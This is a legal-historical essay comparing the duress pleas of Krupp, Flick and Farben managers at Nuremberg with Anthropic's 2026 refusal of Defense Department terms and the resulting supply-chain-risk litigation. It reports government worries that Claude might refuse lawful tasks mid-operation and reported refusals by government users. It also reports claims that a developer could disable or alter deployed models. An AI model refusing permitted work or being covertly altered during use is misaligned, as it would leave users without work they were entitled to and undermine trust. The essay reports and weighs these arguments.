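A bigger difficulty is inferring what each of eleven men thought from the "ardent desire" of a firm. The judges said that guilt was personal and that a seat on Krupp's directorate was not enough to prove it. They also acknowledged in Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the men had taken part in different ways and to different extents, and said they would allow for this in the sentences. But their test depended on each man's beliefs and will, and much of their evidence was about the company.

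Ewald Loeser is an awkward case because the presiding judge, Hu Anderson, was convinced that Loeser had belonged to the underground against Hitler since before he joined Krupp in 1937. The Gestapo arrested him over the July 1944 plot, and he escaped execution only because Allied troops freed him before his trial. He had also resigned from Krupp during the war after a disagreement over policy. Anderson wrote in *United States v Krupp* that he would have voted to acquit Loeser if guilt were a matter of discretion. He did not think it was, so he agreed to the conviction but said the time already served was ample punishment.

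Loeser's will did not coincide with Hitler's on most subjects, so his conviction makes sense only if the test concerns the particular act, in this case using forced workers. He could have opposed the regime and still wanted forced workers for his firm.

### A plant against a camp

The judges also rejected the plea because the harm the defendants did was out of proportion to the danger they faced. The Krupp judges applied *Wharton*'s condition about proportion, which the Flick tribunal had only quoted. They concluded that disobedience would in all likelihood have led, at worst, to Alfried Krupp losing his plant and the other defendants losing their jobs.

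The plea fails easily on that finding. Heller notes that the judges cited *Wharton* again for the rule that fear of losing property cannot support a plea of duress. Section 52 of the German code would have led to the same result.

The finding is a prediction, and the defendants disputed it. It has some support from a defence exhibit, which showed that the High Command had dismissed a General Thoenissen from the service because he refused to deport French workers to Germany. The judges mentioned him when discussing the law on deportation and did not connect him with necessity. One general's case is limited evidence about industrialists, but he lost his post, as the judges thought most of the defendants would have.

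They also thought that these men had unusual protection. Krupp was the only business of its kind that could operate as a family enterprise, without the burdens of a corporate structure. Its senior officials were important in German industry and, in the words printed in Nuernberg Military Tribunal, "far from lacking influential friends".

The judges wrote that even if the defendants were right about the danger, in a concentration camp they "would not have been in a worse plight" than the thousands of people they had exposed every day to starvation, air raids and death. The judges also found the difference in numbers between the dozen defendants and their thousands of victims thought-provoking.

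This is probably the most demanding passage in the three judgments. It implies that a director should have gone to a concentration camp himself rather than use its inmates. The tribunal that tried the SS killing squads was more lenient in principle, since it would have excused even a man forced at gunpoint to kill. Heller treats these as a narrow and a broad approach to the same requirement. They are hard to reconcile, because it is odd that a man may kill someone to save his own life but may not employ an inmate to stay out of a camp where he might die. The number of victims may explain some of the difference, and so may the months a manager had to look for a way out.

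The comparison also leaves out the point that refusing would not have helped the workers, which counted heavily for the directors in the Flick case. If Krupp had gone to a camp, the state would presumably have put someone else in charge of the plant and sent the same people to work there. It is strange to weigh a director's sacrifice against suffering it would not have prevented.

This reply is fairly convincing about the employment of forced workers, but much less so about how the firm treated them. Krupp's managers could probably have let the girls at Rolling Mill II into the shelter without being sent to a camp for it, and that would have made a difference to the girls. The judges' comparison would have been stronger if they had separated the harm of forced labour from the harm of mistreatment.

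### Defying the Gestapo

Defence witnesses described Krupp officials as decent men who had taken risks for others. One affidavit concerned Robert Waller, a Jewish electrical engineer who had worked for the firm for twenty years. Other employees wanted him dismissed, but Max Ihn, one of the defendants, arranged protection for him. After the attacks on Jews in November 1938, when the firm could no longer keep Waller, Ihn had it pay him about eight months' salary so that he could emigrate, and hid the payment from those in power.

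The judges saw "a flat contradiction" in the defence. The defendants said they had obeyed the state's directives because they feared grievous injury, but also that they had violated directives and even defied the Gestapo to help the victims. The judges gave three instances.

The Gestapo ordered interference with the pregnancies of eastern workers. A Krupp doctor did not want to obey, because the order violated the law and medical ethics, but he was afraid to take a stand unless the firm's officials supported him. The defence claimed that they had supported him without reservation.

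Counsel for Krupp and Ihn also told the judges that the state took "ruthless action" against managers who continued peacetime production. But Kraus, a defence witness who became a plant director in December 1944, testified that the Cast Steel Factory was still making chemical containers, motor vehicles and even milk cans in the later years of the war. Inspectors always objected, and there were "great arguments". According to Nuernberg Military Tribunal, one commission tried to shut down some of this production to release workers for war production, but as far as the judges could tell, the firm suffered no consequences.

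In the last instance, Krupp's officials became convinced in 1943 that Germany had lost the war, and the firm began selling its 200 million Reichsmarks in government bonds gradually and in secret. Near the end of the war it still held 68 million, because selling everything would have looked defeatist. Schroeder, the head of accounting, said that the firm had a responsibility to the workers whose livelihood depended on it. The judges pointed out in Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the sales were treason, punishable by death, and exactly what the Gestapo was supposed to detect.

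Krupp's managers could have feared the secret police and still sold the bonds, because frightened people still take some risks, particularly secret ones. Nobody outside the firm needed to know why it was selling bonds, whereas the labour office would have noticed at once if Krupp had refused the office's workers. But the sales show that the management was willing to risk execution to protect the firm's money, which makes it harder to believe that it could take no risks over forced labour.

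The milk cans are better evidence because the inspectors knew about them. They also damage the defence, though the judges did not spell out how. The defendants said they needed forced labour because they had too few workers to fill their war quotas, but some of those workers were making goods that the inspectors wanted the firm to stop producing. The judges left open how far these goods were related to the war, so the point is tentative, but it suggests that the firm had a little room to ask for fewer workers.

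The argument from contradiction also counts against defendants who helped the workers, because their help becomes evidence that they were not afraid. Other tribunals counted resistance in a defendant's favour. Heller reports that the judges in the Pohl case required anyone who received a plainly illegal order to protest as far as he safely could. The judges in the killing-squads trial suspected that a man who never tried to get out of his assignment did not much want to. By these standards, supporting the doctor ought to have helped the defendants. The Krupp judges could reply that this support proved the managers could stand up to an order they really disliked, and that they do not seem to have disliked the labour programme that much.

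### Hebert's two claims

In his dissent, Hebert made a legal claim and a factual claim, either of which would have been enough to reject the plea that his colleagues had accepted from Farben's managers.

Judge Hebert argued that nobody could escape guilt by showing that a government had compelled him. He relied on Article II(4)(b), the rule on government orders. In his opinion, printed in Nuernberg Military Tribunal, he wrote that a defence of necessity was "utterly inconsistent" with the law and that compulsion could affect only a man's sentence.

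Counsel for the Farben defendants had argued the opposite. They quoted *Wharton*'s statement that necessity "creates the law, it supersedes rules", and concluded in Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the article did not apply to a plea of necessity. Their argument goes too far, since a plea that superseded every rule would also supersede the conditions that *Wharton* sets for it. Heller's simpler objection to Hebert is that even the judges in the killing-squads trial, who had little sympathy for the defence, distinguished superior orders from necessity.

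Hebert also pointed out that the main Nuremberg tribunal had not accepted a necessity defence from men under strict military discipline, who faced the most severe penalties for disobedience, and he thought it made no sense to accept one from businessmen. Heller finds considerable merit in this, because the Nazis depended on industrialists far more than on individual officers. He doubts that refusing to use slave labour could have been more dangerous than refusing to execute Jews, and the killing-squad defendants had admitted that the punishment for refusing to execute Jews was a transfer. This is a good reason to doubt that the Farben managers were in great danger, but it does not show that the defence should be unavailable to someone who was.

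Hebert's factual claim is the stronger of the two. He found no substantial credible proof that any of the defendants had opposed the state's solution to the labour shortage. They had sometimes worried that forced labour was inefficient, but Farben "gladly utilized each new source of manpower as it developed". They would have preferred German workers, but Hebert did not think that preferring not to commit a crime excused it.

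Hebert also rejected the assumption behind the acquittals, that the state had imposed the quotas. He wrote that Farben had largely set its own quotas, because it was part of the German programme of war production and planners led by Krauch had fitted the company's capacity to the needs of the war. If this is right, the managers could hardly claim that the quotas had forced them to find more workers. Hebert concluded, as the Krupp judges had, that the defendants' will coincided with the government's. He believed that men with their power and influence could have avoided such widespread use of slave labour "in numberless ways".

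### A man who had already decided

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed a similar problem in a 1969 article, "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility". A man called Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone else then threatens to punish him if he doesn't do it, with a penalty so harsh that any reasonable person would give in. Jones does it. Frankfurt thought Jones's responsibility depends on what moved him to act.

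Suppose the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts only out of fear. Frankfurt thought that this Jones was coerced and not responsible. Now suppose Jones stays calm. He understands the threat and would have given in to it, but he acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt held the calm Jones responsible, even though the threat left him no real prospect of doing anything else.

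The calm Jones is much like the Krupp defendants as their judges saw them, and his case supports the judges' approach. It also exposes a problem with the test in the main Nuremberg judgment, which was whether moral choice was in fact possible. Read literally, this test would excuse the calm Jones because of a threat that made no difference to him. The Farben majority partly avoided this problem by denying the plea to anyone who showed initiative. But a manager could willingly use forced labour without ever taking the initiative, because the state kept sending him workers. The Farben rule would probably excuse him, though the Krupp rule would not.

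The Krupp judges' two formulas give different answers for the frightened Jones. One requires that the threat made him do what he otherwise would not have done, and he fails it because he would have done the same thing without the threat. He meets the other because fear had overpowered his will when he acted. The judges did not notice that the formulas could conflict, perhaps because they thought both showed guilt at Krupp.

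Jones also differs from the industrialists in that he made up his mind before anybody threatened him. The quotas and penalties may already have been in place when a German manager first wanted Russian prisoners. If he wanted them only because he was afraid of missing a quota, his eagerness resulted from the threat and should not count against him. Hebert's point about who set the quotas therefore matters more than his point about how gladly Farben took the workers. A company that chose its own level of production, and wanted forced labour to reach it, is much closer to the calm Jones.

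### The industrialists' reply

In 1950, while Alfried Krupp was still in prison, Tilo von Wilmowsky, a relative of the Krupps and a former executive in their business, published *Warum wurde Krupp verurteilt?* ("Why was Krupp convicted?"). He admitted that the firm had used slave labour but repeated the defence's argument that necessity excused it. In the war emergency, he wrote, a businessman had "no more escape from this pattern of governmental coercion" than a labourer did. He also described the Krupps as politically neutral and loyal to every German government, and said they regarded obedience to national authority as a "categorical imperative".

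These arguments do not fit together well. Somebody who obeys because he believes it is his duty is not acting out of fear. His plea is superior orders, which under Law No. 10 could at best reduce his sentence. The comparison with a labourer is also poor, because Krupp had 200 million Reichsmarks in bonds to sell and the workers it wanted back from leave in Holland did not.

A 1953 review in the *Yale Law Journal* called the book propaganda and used the bond sales as evidence against it. It also cited a witness who, at the Krupps' home in 1940, had listened with a group of industrialists to radio news of the German advance. The men pointed to places in Holland and shared out the factories there, saying "this one is yours". Although the reviewer was openly hostile to Wilmowsky and to Krupp's release, and the story concerns plunder rather than labour, it is hard to reconcile with Wilmowsky's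 portrayal of businessmen as helpless.

Defence counsel had made a more careful argument in their opening statement, part of which is in Nuernberg Military Tribunal. They said that the prosecution had not shown that these defendants took part in expanding the foreign labour programme as such. This may be true, but the judges convicted the men for what they did with the workers, not for having started the programme.

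The defence has a much better case against Hebert's legal claim. If compulsion can only reduce a sentence, a manager who hated forced labour and had no safe way to refuse it was as guilty as one who went to Paris to recruit. The Flick tribunal had found that no plant could effectively object to the workers it received. Given that finding, nearly every German employer who ran a war plant with forced labour would be guilty under Hebert's rule.

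Someone who agrees with Hebert could say that a crime does not become lawful because many people commit it. Prosecutors can also choose whom to charge, as they did when they tried only 41 men from the three groups, and Law No. 10 allowed a penalty as light as a fine. These are fair points, but a conviction is serious even when the penalty is light, and it is hard to justify convicting a man for something he could not reasonably have avoided.

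Hebert worried about the opposite danger. Heller quotes his warning that the Flick ruling gave "unbridled license" for war crimes, since a government could excuse everyone who followed its regulations just by making them compulsory and terrorising the population. The Krupp test deals with both dangers better than Hebert's rule. It leaves a defence for a manager who was truly unwilling, but a dictatorship cannot create that defence for a willing manager simply by threatening him.

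## Anthropic's refusal of the US Defense Department's terms

The Nuremberg judges had to estimate what would have happened to a director who refused the state, whereas court documents record much of what happened after Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic kept two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One court found that the first designation was unlawful retaliation. Another upheld the second by two votes to one, and in late November Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether that court would reconsider.

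### The contract and the two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, and in July it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

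Anthropic always restricted how the department could use Claude. The restrictions were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit gave an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude picks out a military target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the weapon. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual restrictions and could not see directly how the department used its models.

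In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing a new deployment on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address. The first objection would no longer apply once models were reliable enough, but the second would remain because the company was refusing something the law might well allow. That was harder for the department to accept from a supplier.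 Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was by then negotiating against a general policy.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

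Lin thought these threats were inconsistent, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. They are not strictly contradictory, since a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But forcing a suspected saboteur to supply the armed forces would be odd, which makes it harder to believe that Hegseth feared sabotage. He did not use the Act, so the case does not show how a developer would fare if it resisted a direct order to supply.

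Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

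Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that made aircraft parts for the air force from using Claude to answer customers' questions.

Several agencies stopped using Claude within days. Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

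### Two statutes, two courts

Both statutes let the department exclude a supplier that might compromise its technology, but Congress worded them differently and gave the courts different roles.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
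| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| What the designation protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Under the 2018 Act, a supplier has 60 days to take its case to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court may review the decision. Hickey (2026) reported in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Anthropic filed there on 9 March. On the same day, Anthropic sued in California to challenge the § 3252 designation and the public orders from Trump and Hegseth.

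The government's lawyers soon described the § 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an update from the law firm Wiley, the government's lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. Contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told them not to. The lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with the company.

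### The government's case

The government's basic argument was that elected officials decide how the armed forces fight, within legal limits set by Congress and the courts. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits takes away some of that choice. Hegseth called this a "veto power" over military operations.

Michael made the security argument in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the department had broken one of its restrictions. He also thought the company had become less trustworthy during the negotiations, because it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, taken the dispute to the press and questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. In a later declaration he added that Anthropic's leaders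 had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions, a requirement that a commander could reasonably find alarming.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". But he objects to the uncertainty that arises when the armed forces depend on a vendor that has reserved control over lawful uses.

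During the litigation, the government moved away from its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off. Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is on the department's systems. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael warned of a shutdown during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

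A better argument is that Anthropic trains Claude, before delivery, to follow a set of principles, and a model trained this way might refuse a lawful task at a bad moment. The department tests each version before using it, but tests cannot cover every situation. This worry applies to some extent to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers because it had told the department which lawful uses it opposed. That gave the department a sensible reason to buy from someone else, but it is weak evidence that the company would secretly tamper with its product.

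### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the § 3252 designation. In her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that the president's order would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The government had never applied the supply-chain label to a domestic company. According to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, she described the president's order as a permanent debarment with no process before or after it.

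The injunction left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. On the First Amendment, she asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions and, if so, whether the government would have done the same without it. She found plenty of evidence that the criticism was a substantial reason. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk, and the private negotiations had stayed polite.

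The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The government barred the company from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond, and had shown no emergency that would excuse this. Given that chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models.

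Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, so a company that argues openly over a contract is not an "adversary", even if it is stubborn. Hegseth had also broken the required procedure. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only bare statements that none were available. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

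Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael's memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and his "very close" email followed two days later. In April, senior White House officials discussed with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, a new and more powerful Anthropic model. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and entered judgment for some agencies that had taken no final action. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

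### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (the United States was then fighting Iran). The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

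At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was scathing about Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The court split the same way on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the statute. He relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and on the fact that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also relied on a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure that Claude would work as needed.

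Lin had looked at similar incidents and thought them minor. In her account, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with a comment from an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. These details considerably weaken the majority's examples, but the worry about restrictions built into a model remains.

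The wording of the 2018 Act also helped the government. It covers manipulation by "any person", so the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But manipulation appears in a list that begins with sabotage, and it is a stretch to group openly declared restrictions with sabotage. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for contractors.

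The majority rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, and then given it a fair chance to contest them. Under the 2018 Act, an agency may give notice after excluding a company if it finds an urgent national security need.

The majority disagreed with Lin on free speech. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that the department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Amodei published a long article on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and the department kept negotiating.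 It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause.

Katsas better explains what started the dispute, because Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and made it conditional on the contract term. But a contract disagreement does not explain why the president barred Anthropic from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth told private companies to stop dealing with it. Lin's explanation, that the administration wanted to make an example of a critic, fits those measures better. The two courts reviewed different orders, so each could be largely right about the order it reviewed.

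Henderson dissented. Reason reported that she concluded the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, and so did not reach the First Amendment question. Her view would have ended the case without any finding about Hegseth's motives.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). If the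 full court declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

Under the current rulings, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. But it may not enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the agencies covered by Lin's judgment may not stop dealing with Anthropic merely because the president told them to.

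### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI, three of Anthropic's main competitors, also received agreements from the department in mid-2025, each with the same $200 million limit. Hegseth's January order applied to any AI contract, so any developer signing a new one on the standard terms had to allow any lawful use. At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

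OpenAI announced a deal with the department on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so the memo is poor evidence of how good the safeguards were. It does suggest that OpenAI had sought some protection in the system itself. Lin quoted the memo because the government relied on it, and did not need to examine the terms of OpenAI, Google or xAI.

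Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity. But their employers were willing to supply the department, so Anthropic's refusal might change who supplied the AI more than what the department could do with it. The Flick directors had made a similar argument about forced labour, though nobody in Anthropic's position faced a concentration camp for refusing.

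### What refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

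Most of the projected loss came from other companies that might drop Claude to protect their government business. The department's own contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. A developer deciding whether to refuse would therefore have to consider its other customers' reactions as well as the disputed contract.

Neither court established how much Anthropic lost. Lin accepted the forecast because the government had offered nothing to rebut it, and she wrote that the measures threatened to cripple the company. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit treated the risk as "relatively contained". The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown, but Lin gave the revenue reports little weight because they covered a period when her injunction had already suspended the measures at issue in her case.

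She was right that those reports could not show what the full boycott would have done. But her injunction did not cover the § 4713 designation, which remained in force throughout. Anthropic kept growing under it, at least before the department's 180-day period for removing Claude ended. This suggests that the company could afford to lose the department as a customer. It is much less clear whether it could have afforded to lose every company that also sold to the department.

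## Four views of an AI developer's duty under pressure

Anthropic's refusal of the US Defense Department's terms started a wider argument about what an AI developer should do when a government wants more than the developer is willing to give. Some people think it should supply anything the law allows. Some admire Anthropic for holding out, while others think OpenAI did better by signing and adding safeguards of its own. Still others think the companies went wrong years earlier, when they began building something states were bound to want. People do not always stick to one of these views, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended two of them in one weekend.

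### Elected officials decide

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, based his case for deference on how laws are made. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). In his view, a company that adds its own rules takes over a job that belongs to elected officials and their agencies. He did want guardrails "tuned for military applications", and said the department already had rules for hard cases, such as a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for a human to react.

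Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, as saying that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond the law in choosing their customers wants a "corporatocracy". His better argument is about wording. In a post reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asks what counts as autonomous, what counts as defensive, and what happens when troops defend something in the middle of an attack. Usage restrictions give the supplier a say in how these questions are answered.

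Michael ran into this difficulty during the negotiations. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he says in Pirate Wires. He was also alarmed at how much the department depended on one company, since Claude had until recently been the only model authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) quotes him wondering what would happen if a guardrail caused a refusal in the next fight and left troops at risk.

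Leamer (2026), who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote in the *Washington Times* that moral responsibility for military force lies with elected leaders, whom voters can hold to account, not with private contractors. He is right that voters can do this, but the Flick judges ruled that international criminal law also binds private citizens, so a contractor cannot leave all the responsibility to officials if the use of force turns out to be a crime.

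The heads of the AI companies accept part of this. Altman said it would terrify him if AI companies acted as though they had more power than the government. When a television interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). But he was arguing for more regulation, which is different from letting one department decide.

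Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, likes Luckey's argument but makes a harsher one. In January Amodei had said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if AI will be that powerful, a company that keeps the final say over its use is building a power base that could rival the US military, and the government will not tolerate it. In his view, if Anthropic does not accept a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. The venture capital firm a16z makes a similar point with an imaginary company, McBombalds, which has nuclear weapons and a kill-switch and assures everyone that its executives can be trusted, though the firm admits that the right response to McBombalds is not obvious.

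Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, replies that Thompson slips from predicting what powerful people will do to telling everyone else to accept it. He also doubts that fear of a private superpower explains the department's behaviour, because officials with that fear would have worried about the whole industry. Instead, the department punished one company and signed contracts with its competitors.

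Wiblin replies to Luckey that "believing in democracy" can mean that elected leaders make the laws, or that everyone must do whatever work those leaders ask for, which is more typical of dictatorships. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. The poll is a fair reply to someone who appeals to the will of the people, although it has no legal force. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* grants that the department may refuse to sign contracts that restrict it, but objects to the department signing one, demanding a change and then threatening to destroy the supplier.

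Much of Michael's case still holds after these replies. A commander has good reason to want a supplier that sets fewer conditions, and Amodei agreed that the department could choose one. The replies refute only the inference that a company has a duty to sell to the government because the government has the right to decide how it fights.

The case for deference also depends heavily on what counts as "lawful". Flick's plants received forced labour under German decrees, and the tribunal still called the forced-labour programme criminal. A developer that defers to its government therefore has to count international law as law, and it needs somebody who can say when a request breaks it.

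### Refuse certain uses at any price

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argues for refusal, though he is not a pacifist. He writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He calls partly autonomous weapons vital and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence.

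On surveillance, he argues that the law was written when watching everybody was too much work. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, for millions of people. On this view, "any lawful use" permits something that Congress never seriously considered. Even Thompson is uneasy about this. He agrees that many safeguards against surveillance existed only because it was difficult, and that AI removes the difficulty, but he wants Congress to fix the problem with new laws.

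Unlike the objection about surveillance, the one about weapons rests on what the product can do. Amodei says Anthropic offered to help the department make the models reliable enough, but the department did not accept. A manufacturer that refuses to sell brakes it thinks will fail is hardly usurping the government, so this objection is easier to reconcile with Michael's view.

*Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), supports both refusals. It notes that authoritarian governments already use AI to track dissent and that democracies can be tempted to do the same.

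This view differs from the others in holding that a developer should refuse even if the government punishes it. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that, hours before OpenAI announced its agreement, Anthropic said "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. A firm that keeps to such a statement will never need to plead coercion, because it will not have done what the government demanded.

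This position is easier to state than to keep for years. Google left Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested in 2018, but it later went back to working with the department. Anthropic dropped a different promise in the same week that it defied Hegseth. According to PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, the company had pledged never to train a system unless it could guarantee the safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

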